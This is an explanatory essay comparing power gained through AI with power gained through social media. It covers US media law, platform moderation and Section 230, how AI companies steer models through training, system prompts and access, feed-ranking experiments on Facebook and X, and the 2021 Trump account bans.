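# How power gained through AI differs from power gained through social media

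## Private power over public speech, and what an AI company controls

A power shift is a lasting change in who can get others to act, or in who can act without them. Social media caused one in the 2000s and 2010s, when a few private companies began deciding which posts stayed online and how many people saw them, largely before any legislature had written a law about this. Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause similar shifts, since many people now ask a chatbot what they once asked a search engine or looked up in a newspaper. It may also shift power in ways that have little to do with public speech. An employer can use software to supervise workers, one person can produce the paperwork of a whole office, the owner of a strong AI model can choose its customers, and a government may need fewer officials to carry out an order.

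Private influence over public debate is older than both AI and social media. American law had already dealt with it in newspapers and broadcasting, and reached opposite results for the two.

### Newspapers and broadcasters

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* printed two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader who was running for the Florida House of Representatives. Tornillo demanded that the paper print his replies in full, citing a 1913 Florida law that gave candidates this right, and the paper refused. His side argued that the press had changed since 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment and starting a paper was cheap. By the early 1970s chains and other groups owned nearly half of American dailies, and only 4 percent of large cities had effective competition between papers. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that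 this argument might have some merit but unanimously struck down the law. The Court reasoned that an order to print is as much a command as an order not to print, and that it uses up space and money and gives editors a reason to avoid controversy. Even if printing a reply cost a paper nothing, the law would still have the government making decisions that belong to editors.

Newspaper owners were still subject to general law. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1945 that antitrust law applies to the press, and people could sue a paper for libel, though Justice Byron White complained in a separate opinion that another decision issued the same day had made such suits much harder to win. According to an earlier opinion that the Court quoted, a publisher's power to promote a point of view was otherwise limited only by the need for enough readers and advertisers and by the integrity of the paper's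 own staff.

Radio stations, unlike newspapers, could be made to carry replies. Before 1927 stations picked their own frequencies and drowned one another out, so Congress set up a commission to hand out licenses. Its successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), enforced duties that came with the license. A station that gave time to one candidate had to offer the same to rivals, and under the "fairness doctrine" it had to cover public issues and give each side a fair hearing. In 1964 a Pennsylvania station carried a preacher's attack on the writer Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered the station to give Cook free time to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) upheld that order, five years before the *Herald* won its case. The Court reasoned that because frequencies were scarce and the government gave them to some and denied them to others, the public's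 right to hear outranked the station's right to choose. The right of reply therefore depended on the scarcity of the medium rather than the influence of its owner. The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987.

Regulators also limited how much one company could own. For a time nobody could own both a daily newspaper and a full-power broadcast station serving the same community, or more than 20 AM and 20 FM radio stations nationwide. The FCC (2026) has repealed the national television limit, which barred a company from owning stations that together reached more than 39 percent of the country's television households. From January 11, 2027, it intends to judge television station mergers case by case. Jacobson (2026), in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*, reports challenges to the repeal in two federal appeals courts. Licensing also gives officials a hold over broadcasters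 that they lack over newspapers, because broadcast licenses come up for renewal. In November 2026 a dispute of this kind reached a federal court, where the judge temporarily halted an early review that the FCC had opened into the licenses of ABC's stations, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Court Ruling Halts FCC Early License Review of ABC Stations* (2026).

### What platforms added

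A platform is a service that hosts and ranks what its users post, such as Facebook or X. Unlike a newspaper, which picks a small number of writers, a platform lets nearly everyone post, and its power comes from what it does with their posts afterward.

*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) opens with a case from July 2016, when a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile vanished from Facebook while still streaming. It came back a few hours later with a warning label, and protests followed across the country. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. The video had reached the public without an editor's approval, which would have been nearly impossible a generation earlier, but one company could still make it disappear without giving a reason that outsiders could check.

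A platform can remove a post or, more subtly, leave it online but keep it out of feeds. It does this through its feed algorithm, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such demotion needs a justification just as removal does, because people speak in order to reach someone. Brown grants that nobody is owed a large audience, and that a post which sinks because the software predicts little interest in it is a harder case than one the company has pushed down. Attention is very unequal even without deliberate demotion. Brown cites a finding that the top 1 percent of authors on Twitter, now X, received 80 percent of views. Researchers have also run experiments to test how much the ordering of posts changes what readers think.

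Platforms also set rules for speech and enforce them through content moderation, which means decisions to remove, label or restrict posts and accounts. Klonick drew on interviews and internal documents at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and found detailed rulebooks, trained staff who applied them and regular procedures for revising them. She concluded that these companies were the "New Governors" of online speech, standing between the state and the speaker. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had already called the company "more like a government than a traditional company." Unlike a government, Facebook cannot jail anyone, and users can leave, although they give up their audience if they do. But users of these services also had no vote. Klonick traces moderation to American free-speech norms, a sense of corporate responsibility and the wish to keep users on the site, and only the last of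 these gave users any leverage.

For some years the companies built up this private government. Meta, Facebook's owner, had about 40,000 people working on safety and moderation by 2020, and it set up an oversight board that works somewhat like a court. Klonick's *Big Speech* dates the retreat to five weeks in the fall of 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter, Meta's share price hit its lowest point since 2016, Republicans won the House of Representatives, the EU's Digital Services Act came into force, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a costly race to invest in AI. Musk then gutted the safety team at Twitter, now X, and the site stayed online, which weakened the belief that a platform needed such a team to do business. The timing doesn't prove that these events caused the retreat, but the retreat does show how easily the companies could scale the system back, since no US law had required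 them to build it.

### Why American law left platforms alone

The First Amendment restrains government, so a person whose post Facebook deletes has no constitutional complaint against Facebook. The Supreme Court once made an exception for a town that a corporation owned outright, but later confined it to private bodies that do a job normally done by government. As Klonick recounts, lower courts have refused to treat companies such as AOL and Google as such bodies. Platforms can also invoke the Amendment against government regulation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation choices as the platform's own expression, much as it had treated an editor's choices in Tornillo's case.

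A federal statute also limits online services' liability for what their users post. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not review posts on its forums, was not liable for a libel there. Four years later a New York court held a rival, Prodigy, liable as a publisher because it deleted some posts. A company that moderated its forums thus ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored them. Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts have used the law to dismiss claims ranging from defamation and negligence to housing discrimination. It does not block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

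In 1997 an appeals court widened Section 230's immunity by holding that AOL was protected even if someone had told it that a post was defamatory. The judges reasoned that a service that became liable once notified would delete whatever anybody complained about. Platforms can therefore leave a post up or take it down with little fear of a lawsuit. EFF's *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* (2026) defends the law as a protection for ordinary users, while members of both parties in Congress propose to repeal it or let it expire. Khoo (2026), in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, sees the immunity as one reason platforms grew unchecked, and adds that Congress passed no bill to restrain technology companies between 2008 and 2012, when they extended their control of personal data.

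Section 230 is hard to apply to AI because it covers information provided by someone else, and a chatbot composes its own answers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the question of whether the law covers AI has come up in argument at the Supreme Court. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* finds that lower courts have reached different conclusions. A federal court in California let X keep its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts, but the same court thought Meta might lose its immunity by using AI to improve advertisements. In both cases, a user or advertiser supplied the original material. A company whose chatbot writes a falsehood unprompted has a weaker claim to immunity.

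### What an AI company controls

Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that companies train on large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. The company then trains it further on sample answers and on scores for good and bad ones, until it answers questions, refuses certain requests and keeps to a certain tone. The company selects the text and sets the standard for a good answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that this repeats the problem with platforms, because the makers of the strongest models fix in advance the "constitutions" and guardrails that shape speech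 and access around the world. In Abiri's view, even if a model performs very well, the public may reasonably ask who gave its maker the right to set those rules.

After training, a company can still steer its chatbot through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. The company places this text ahead of the user's first message, and the model processes both together. The instructions can name sources to prefer or a subject to avoid. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, but an employee can edit a system prompt in minutes and change the answers that every user gets.

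Many chatbots also search the web because their training text goes out of date, which gives some power to whoever supplies the search results. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* reports that Google refused OpenAI's request to use its search results. The article also describes a small test from October 2025, in which the answer from Google's chatbot reflected the killing of the commentator Charlie Kirk the month before, while ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answered as if he were alive. One question is weak evidence, and rivals can use other search engines. But a page that ranks low in the search results is unlikely to appear in the chatbot's answer.

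An AI company can also control who uses its models. Most of the strongest models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can therefore set the price, suspend an account, refuse to serve a country or keep its best model for itself. It gives up most of this control if it publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable machines can then run the model with their own system prompt. While a person turned away by a newspaper loses a chance to be heard, a business cut off by an AI company may be unable to get its work done.

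A language model can also act as an AI agent, using software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to find and book the cheapest venue for a meeting. The model writes a command to search a website, and other software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until it has made the booking or reaches its usage limit. Each step takes time on specialized chips. Copying a trained model is cheap, so the number of agents that can work at once depends mostly on chips and electricity. A company with plenty of both can start thousands of agents in an afternoon without hiring anyone.

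Influencing what people see is a different kind of power from doing their work for them. A newspaper, a feed or a chatbot's answer may mislead readers badly, but they still have to vote, buy or obey before anything happens. An AI agent that does the work itself removes that step. Suppose an official wants to send out ten thousand eviction notices that the office's clerks think are unlawful. Control of the news would let the official try to change the clerks' minds, while enough agents would let the official send the notices even if every clerk refused. The clerks are an example of needed cooperation, meaning the people who must go along with an order before it takes effect and who can therefore refuse. Agents do not eliminate needed cooperation, since people still have to enforce the notices and keep the computers running. Some of it also shifts to the AI company, which can refuse if it is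 able to shut off the official's account.

### Five questions

A newspaper chain, a feed and a fleet of agents have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who gains power, and over whom? The same chatbot can strengthen its maker against its users and those users against their landlords or insurers.
2. By what means? A deleted account, a rewritten system prompt and a thousand agents call for different remedies.
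3. Whose cooperation does the stronger party still need? The *Herald* needed readers and advertisers, and either group could walk away.
4. Can outsiders see it? Tornillo could read the editorials against him. A user whose posts have stopped appearing in other people's feeds may never find out.
5. How can it be undone, and by whom? A platform can restore an account in a minute. An office that has let its clerks go may need years to find and train new ones.

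## Ranking the feed: experiments on Facebook and X

Friends and followed accounts post more than anyone will read, so a feed algorithm has to choose which posts to show first. The simplest method is chronological order, with the newest post on top. Facebook and X instead rank posts by default, estimating how likely a user is to click on, like, share or comment on each post and putting those with high estimates first. X's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow.

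Researchers can learn little about how ranking affects opinions by observing ordinary use. Conservatives tend to follow conservative accounts, so their feeds fill with conservative posts whether or not the software has changed anyone's mind. Researchers therefore assign feeds at random. If two large groups start out alike and only their feeds differ, a later difference in their opinions probably comes from the feeds.

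### A notice on election day

The first very large experiment of this kind tested a message above the feed rather than the order of the posts in it. It ran on Facebook on the day of the US congressional elections, November 2, 2010. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, divided the adult Americans who visited the site that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, with a link to find a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had pressed it and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 saw the same reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder.

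People may press a button without voting, so the researchers looked up 6.3 million of the users in public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' faces than among users who saw nothing. The reminder without faces had no detectable effect. The effect depended on Facebook knowing who users' friends were, which a newspaper printing the same appeal would not have known.

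The message also affected people through their friends. Bond and colleagues counted how often each pair of friends interacted on the site and treated the top fifth of friendships as close, which gave the average user about ten close friends. Each close friend who received the message raised a user's chance of voting by about 0.22 percentage points, while other Facebook friends made no measurable difference. The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. The estimate for close friends is less certain because it comes from multiplying a very small effect by a very large number of friendships. Some of that influence may have passed between friends in person.

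Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already pressing most people to vote. The direct effect was 0.24 percentage points after they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment it was 0.17 points, which could have been chance. They multiplied the 0.24 points by the 14.5 million users who had received the message and could be matched to voting records, which gives about 35,000 votes. The records came from 13 states with about 40 percent of the country's registered voters, so they divided by 0.4 to estimate roughly 90,000 votes nationwide. The same method gave 180,000 more votes through close friends.

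This time the researchers also tested the banner at the top of the page separately from the feed stories about friends who had voted. Only the banner had a detectable effect on close friends. The stories competed with everything else in the feed and had no button or link to a polling place.

Both experiments chose the groups at random, so neither party stood to gain. A company could show the banner only to users it expected to vote for one party, adding votes for that side without persuading anyone. Users who did not get the banner would have no reason to suspect that others did. Neither experiment tested this kind of targeting, and its effect would matter only in a close race. Bond and colleagues point to Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes and with that won the presidency.

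### Taking the ranked feed away

Ten years after the first turnout experiment, academics working with Meta tested how ranking the feed affects users. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed around the presidential election, from late September to late December 2020, and left a comparison group on the ranked feed.

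*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services, and that some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of the feed.

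After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their positions on issues, knowledge of the election, turnout or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Two related experiments had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, and the other cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

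The researchers suggested several reasons. Three months may have been too short, and opinions are hard to move in the middle of a heated campaign. Politics is also a small part of Facebook, where posts linking to political news made up only 3.9 percent of what American adults saw. People with a chronological feed also still had friends with the ranked one, who passed along what they saw there.

According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the collaboration, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

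Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the published study did not mention 63 emergency changes Meta made to the ranked feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The ranked feed was the comparison group, so the comparison shifted partway through. Using other data from Meta, they calculated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in this period. Some of the ranked feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one may therefore have come from temporary measures. This affects the findings about what people saw more than those about what they believed. Still, the experiment compared chronological order with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's feed, and outsiders do not know exactly when most of the changes began or what they did.

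### Switching X's algorithm on

Meta's experiment took ranking away from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested adding ranking for people who didn't have it. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". About three-quarters of the participants were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

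The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. X took no part. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had begun on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Some people in each group stayed on their original feed and others switched, so the study was two experiments, one on moving to the algorithm and one on moving off it.

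People whom the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not have the opposite effect.

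| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. But the estimates are rough. The first has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large as reported. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of that shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small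 to test this reliably.

Seven weeks of the algorithm changed what some participants thought about Ukraine or Trump's legal troubles. It did not make participants more likely to call themselves Republicans, and it did not change affective polarization.

### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their chronological feed and the feed ranked by the algorithm. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 26.7 percent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3 percent in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent, and that of liberal posts from 32 to 33 percent. The participants,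 who included more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, still saw more liberal than conservative posts in the ranked feed, but the gap was slightly smaller.

The more lasting change was in the accounts people followed. Participants who moved to the algorithm began following more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm than in those of people who had never left the chronological setting. This comparison relies on the 599 participants who ran the extension a second time, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. But the new follows would explain why going back to chronological order doesn't restore the old feed.

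This may also explain the result on Facebook. By 2020, the people in Meta's experiment had already used a ranked feed long enough for it to influence which pages and groups they followed. Switching it off left those choices in place. When Gauthier and colleagues made the same change on X, they too found no effect on attitudes. If they had run only that half of their experiment, they might have concluded that X's algorithm had no political influence.

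Studies in which people quit a platform altogether fit this explanation, because quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced polarization. In another, leaving Facebook before the 2020 election seemed to lower support for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

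The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The X experiment switched nobody onto the algorithmic feed and then off it again, so the researchers inferred that the effect persists by comparing two different groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also respond to one differently, in ways that no survey recorded. Switching the ranking on and then off for the same people would be a better test.

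Facebook may also be less political than X. Nobody has tested what happens when people who have always had a chronological Facebook feed get a ranked one, and by now such people would be hard to find. The Meta result still shows that switching off the ranking, as critics of platforms often propose, did little in three months to change the attitudes of people who already had it.

### What a different ranking can do

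X's algorithm left feelings between the parties unchanged, though it was not designed to change them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a ranking designed to change those feelings. A browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed as it loaded. A language model then scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, including support for political violence, hostility to the other party and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged any post with at least four. Before the researchers intervened, about a tenth of the posts participants saw met that threshold.

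The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign. Its 1,256 participants used X as usual for three days and then spent a week with or without an altered feed. The extension pushed the flagged posts far down for some participants and added more of them for others. Afterward, on a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes with about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. Anger and sadness also shifted while people were scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in either. Almost three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

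A week is short, and the lower ends of both estimates are close to zero. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test, which assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the same election. One ranking moved up posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a third added news from credible outlets.

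Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Use of Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while use of X rose by about 20 seconds. These changes are small enough that a company could probably adopt such a ranking without losing much business.

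The effect after months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. But the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, and the extension used by Stray and colleagues did not work in phone apps, where people could still see their usual feeds. A platform could change every user's feed on every device at once, and writers who wanted an audience would start to produce whatever the new ranking favored. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would then be larger, but only a platform could test this.

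A platform could equally use this power to make people angrier at one another. Piccardi and colleagues produced changes of similar size in both directions, and their participants mostly did not notice. It therefore matters a good deal who decides the ranking.

### One owner

At X, that person has been Elon Musk since 2022, when he bought Twitter for about $44 billion and took it private. He renamed it the following year, and one of his companies also makes Grok, the chatbot built into the site. X is smaller than Facebook, but about a fifth of American adults say they use it. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) cites a researcher who points out that journalists and politicians are among the site's most active users, so arguments on X reach many people who never open it.

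The clearest sign that Musk has used the ranking for his own benefit dates from February 2023. During the Super Bowl, a post by President Joe Biden did better than a similar one by Musk. According to press reports that Graham and Andrejevic (2024) recount, Musk then had about 80 engineers change the algorithm to increase the reach of his posts. He seemed to confirm this with a joke picture of one woman, labeled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another labeled "Twitter". He seems to have wanted attention for himself rather than votes for a party.

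Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, and spent more than $200 million on the campaign. Graham and Andrejevic collected engagement figures for posts by Musk and other prominent political accounts from January to late October of that year. A statistical test detected a sudden break in mid-July. After the break, views of Musk's posts rose by 138 percent, compared with 57 percent for the other accounts. Reposts of his posts rose by 238 percent, compared with 152 percent for the others, and likes rose by 186 percent, compared with 130 percent.

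Everyone's numbers went up, so Musk's have to be compared with the others'. If views of Musk's posts had grown only as fast as the others', they would have reached about 1.6 times their earlier level. They reached about 2.4 times that level, roughly half again as many as expected. By the same calculation, reposts were about a third higher than expected and likes about a quarter higher.

Graham and Andrejevic suspect that X changed its algorithm, and the Super Bowl episode gives them some reason to. But July 13 was also the day a gunman tried to kill Trump. Interest in American politics soared, and Musk, the world's richest man, endorsed Trump within hours. People might have rushed to read Musk's posts even if X had changed nothing, and a ranking that already rewarded popular posts would have spread them further. Engagement figures would look much the same in either case. The comparison accounts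 help to rule out a general rise in interest in politics as the cause, but not a rise in interest in Musk.

The evidence of a boost for Republicans in general is weaker. Iyer (2024) explains in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the researchers also compared five accounts from each party. The Republican accounts already had more views before July and gained more afterward, but reposts did not differ significantly between the parties. The sample of ten accounts was also small, and because data from X was limited, the researchers could not be sure they had every post.

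The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also cannot show that Musk tilted the feed to help Trump's campaign, because it took place about a year before he endorsed Trump, though after he bought the company. The tilt also predates his ownership. Earlier researchers studied a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed after it introduced ranking in 2016, and measured how many more people saw a politician's posts when the algorithm was on. The Conversation's *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* reports that the algorithm favored the right in six of the seven countries they examined, with Germany the exception. Few people accused Twitter's owners at the time of favoring conservatives.

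A ranking built to hold attention could produce this tilt without anybody intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, attributes the 2023 result to an algorithm that promotes whatever gets a strong reaction, which on X in the United States happened to be more conservative content. The same software might favor the left in another country or on another platform.

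*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) supports part of this reading. Using data from shortly before Twitter became X, it again found that the algorithm gave right-leaning accounts more exposure. According to a researcher's summary of the paper, most of their advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether an account posted agitating material, what kind of verification badge it had and whether Musk had interacted with it. That makes a simple rule favoring conservatives less likely. But the feed still depended partly on its owner, whose replies and reposts were among the things that helped an account get seen. Musk's account was also the most prominent in the ranked feed. An owner in that position can make other accounts more visible just by using the site.

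The experiments show that X's ranking moved some opinions to the right in 2023, and that deliberately changing a feed can alter how people feel about their political opponents. The claim that Musk ordered such a change for the 2024 election is inferred from the timing and his earlier conduct. Even if he did, American law might well protect it as an editorial choice, given the Supreme Court's treatment of moderation in *Moody v. NetChoice*. X's internal records of ranking changes could settle whether he ordered one, but outsiders cannot see them. X has also cut back the public data that researchers may collect, which was one of the reasons the EU fined it in 2025.

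## The removal of Donald Trump in 2021 and the law that followed

On January 6, 2021, two weeks before Donald Trump's term ended, his supporters stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Within six days Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had suspended Trump's accounts, and Apple, Google and Amazon had cut off Parler, a smaller platform popular with his supporters. Removing a speaker goes further than ranking a feed, which only changes how many people see the speaker's posts.

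### Six days in January

On the day of the riot, Facebook and Twitter locked Trump's accounts for a matter of hours. On January 7, Facebook indefinitely extended its block on his Facebook and Instagram accounts. Twitter let him back, then banned him permanently on January 8 over two posts from that day. In one, Trump wrote that the 75 million people who had voted for him would have a "GIANT VOICE" and would not be treated unfairly. In the other, he said he would skip Biden's inauguration.

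Neither of Trump's two posts called for violence. Twitter (2021) said it had to read them in the context of the riot and of how people were interpreting them, and that they were likely to inspire others to repeat the attack. One concern was that people might see the inauguration as a safe target because Trump would not be there. Twitter was applying a written rule against glorifying violence, but the outcome depended on its own prediction of how people would understand the posts.

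YouTube followed on January 12, also citing its rules against inciting violence, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit* (2025). Some companies outside social media also acted against Trump. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, closed Trump's, according to ZDNet's *Twitter permanently suspends President Trump's account* (2021).

Parler had few rules about what people could post, and after Twitter's ban its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Google removed the app from its store on January 8, and Apple did so the next day. Most people could no longer install it, but those who already had it could keep posting, as could anyone who used the website. Both ran on computers that Parler rented from Amazon, and Parler went offline when Amazon ended that service on the night of January 10.

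Amazon, Apple and Google all blamed Parler for leaving up posts that encouraged violence, and Amazon had sent it 98 examples. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Parler got back online with another host after about five weeks. Apple readmitted the app that spring, after Parler agreed to filter more posts, and Google waited until 2022.

### The Oversight Board and the return of the accounts

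Facebook asked its court-like Oversight Board to review Trump's suspension. In *Referring Former President Trump's Suspension From Facebook to the Oversight Board* (Clegg, 2021), the company's head of global affairs promised that nobody at Facebook, including Mark Zuckerberg, could overrule the board's decision.

The Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR*, issued that May, upheld Facebook's January 7 restriction on Trump but rejected the indefinite penalty. Facebook normally deleted a post, suspended an account for a fixed time or closed it permanently, and no rule provided for an indefinite suspension. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules for other users. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, starting from the January 7 restriction, and let Trump back in early 2023.

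The Board forced Facebook to follow its own rules, which no American court would have done. But it let the company decide how long the ban would last, and it had authority only because Facebook had agreed to obey it. Twitter had no such body. In November 2022, weeks after buying the company, Elon Musk polled users on whether to reinstate Trump. About 52 percent said yes, and Musk restored the account that day. YouTube restored Trump's channel in 2023.

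### Editors or gatekeepers

One can see the bans as ordinary editorial judgment. A newspaper may refuse a president's article, and nobody has a right to an account on a private website. Twitter and Facebook had also given political leaders more leeway than other users for years, reasoning that the public needed to hear from them. They withdrew it only after a violent attack on the US Capitol.

Critics, including some with no sympathy for Trump, objected that a handful of executives were deciding who could take part in politics. A spokesman for the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called the ban problematic and said that lawmakers, rather than company managers, should set the limits of speech. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter at the time, defended the decision but called the precedent dangerous. He wrote that people's ability to use another service had always been the check on Twitter's power,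 but that this check came into doubt when the companies providing infrastructure for those services began refusing customers too. He did not think the companies had coordinated.

The way Trump returned to Twitter supports the critics. He was allowed back after the company got a new owner, who viewed the same two posts and the same riot differently. The ban may have been right in January 2021, but it lasted only as long as the people in charge wanted it to.

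### Florida and Texas try to forbid it

Existing law gave Trump little basis to sue the platforms, since the First Amendment and Section 230 both favored them. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that would have limited the platforms directly.

| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Which platforms | Over $100 million in yearly revenue or 100 million monthly users worldwide | Over 50 million monthly US users |
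| Main limits | Must host political candidates and apply moderation rules consistently; may not push down posts by or about candidates | May not remove, demote or otherwise disfavor posts because of their viewpoint |
| Duties to users | Detailed reasons within seven days; an option to turn off the feed algorithm | Reasons for each removal; an appeal decided within 14 days |
| Enforcement | State fines; users can sue for up to $100,000 per violation | Court orders, but no damages |

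The Florida and Texas laws might not have kept Trump on Twitter. Florida's strongest protection was for candidates, and in January 2021 Trump had lost the 2020 election and not yet entered the next one. Texas let platforms remove speech that directly incites crime, so a court would have had to decide whether Trump's two posts did that. Twitter would have had to defend its prediction before a judge, which it did not have to do in 2021.

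### What *Moody v. NetChoice* settled

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged the Florida and Texas laws before they took effect. It brought facial challenges, which asked the courts to strike down each law as a whole rather than rule on how it applied to a particular service. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law as an intrusion on editorial judgment. Another sided with Texas, reasoning that the platforms' moderation was "not speech".

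In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to send both cases back to the lower courts. A court can strike down an entire law under the First Amendment only if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had looked almost exclusively at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. They had not worked out whether the laws also covered Gmail's filters, customer reviews on the shopping site Etsy, or the ride service Uber, so they could not make that comparison.

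In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless gave the lower courts guidance on the main feeds. She relied on the *Miami Herald* case and on a 1995 decision that let the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay and lesbian group. Kagan wrote that choosing and arranging other people's speech is expression, even if the organizer accepts almost everyone and turns away only a few, and that a state can't override those choices to get a balance of opinions it prefers. Texas had openly said that it wanted to correct a tilt against conservatives, so its law would probably fail for these feeds even under a lenient test. Kagan left states free to pursue a variety of views by other means, such as competition law.

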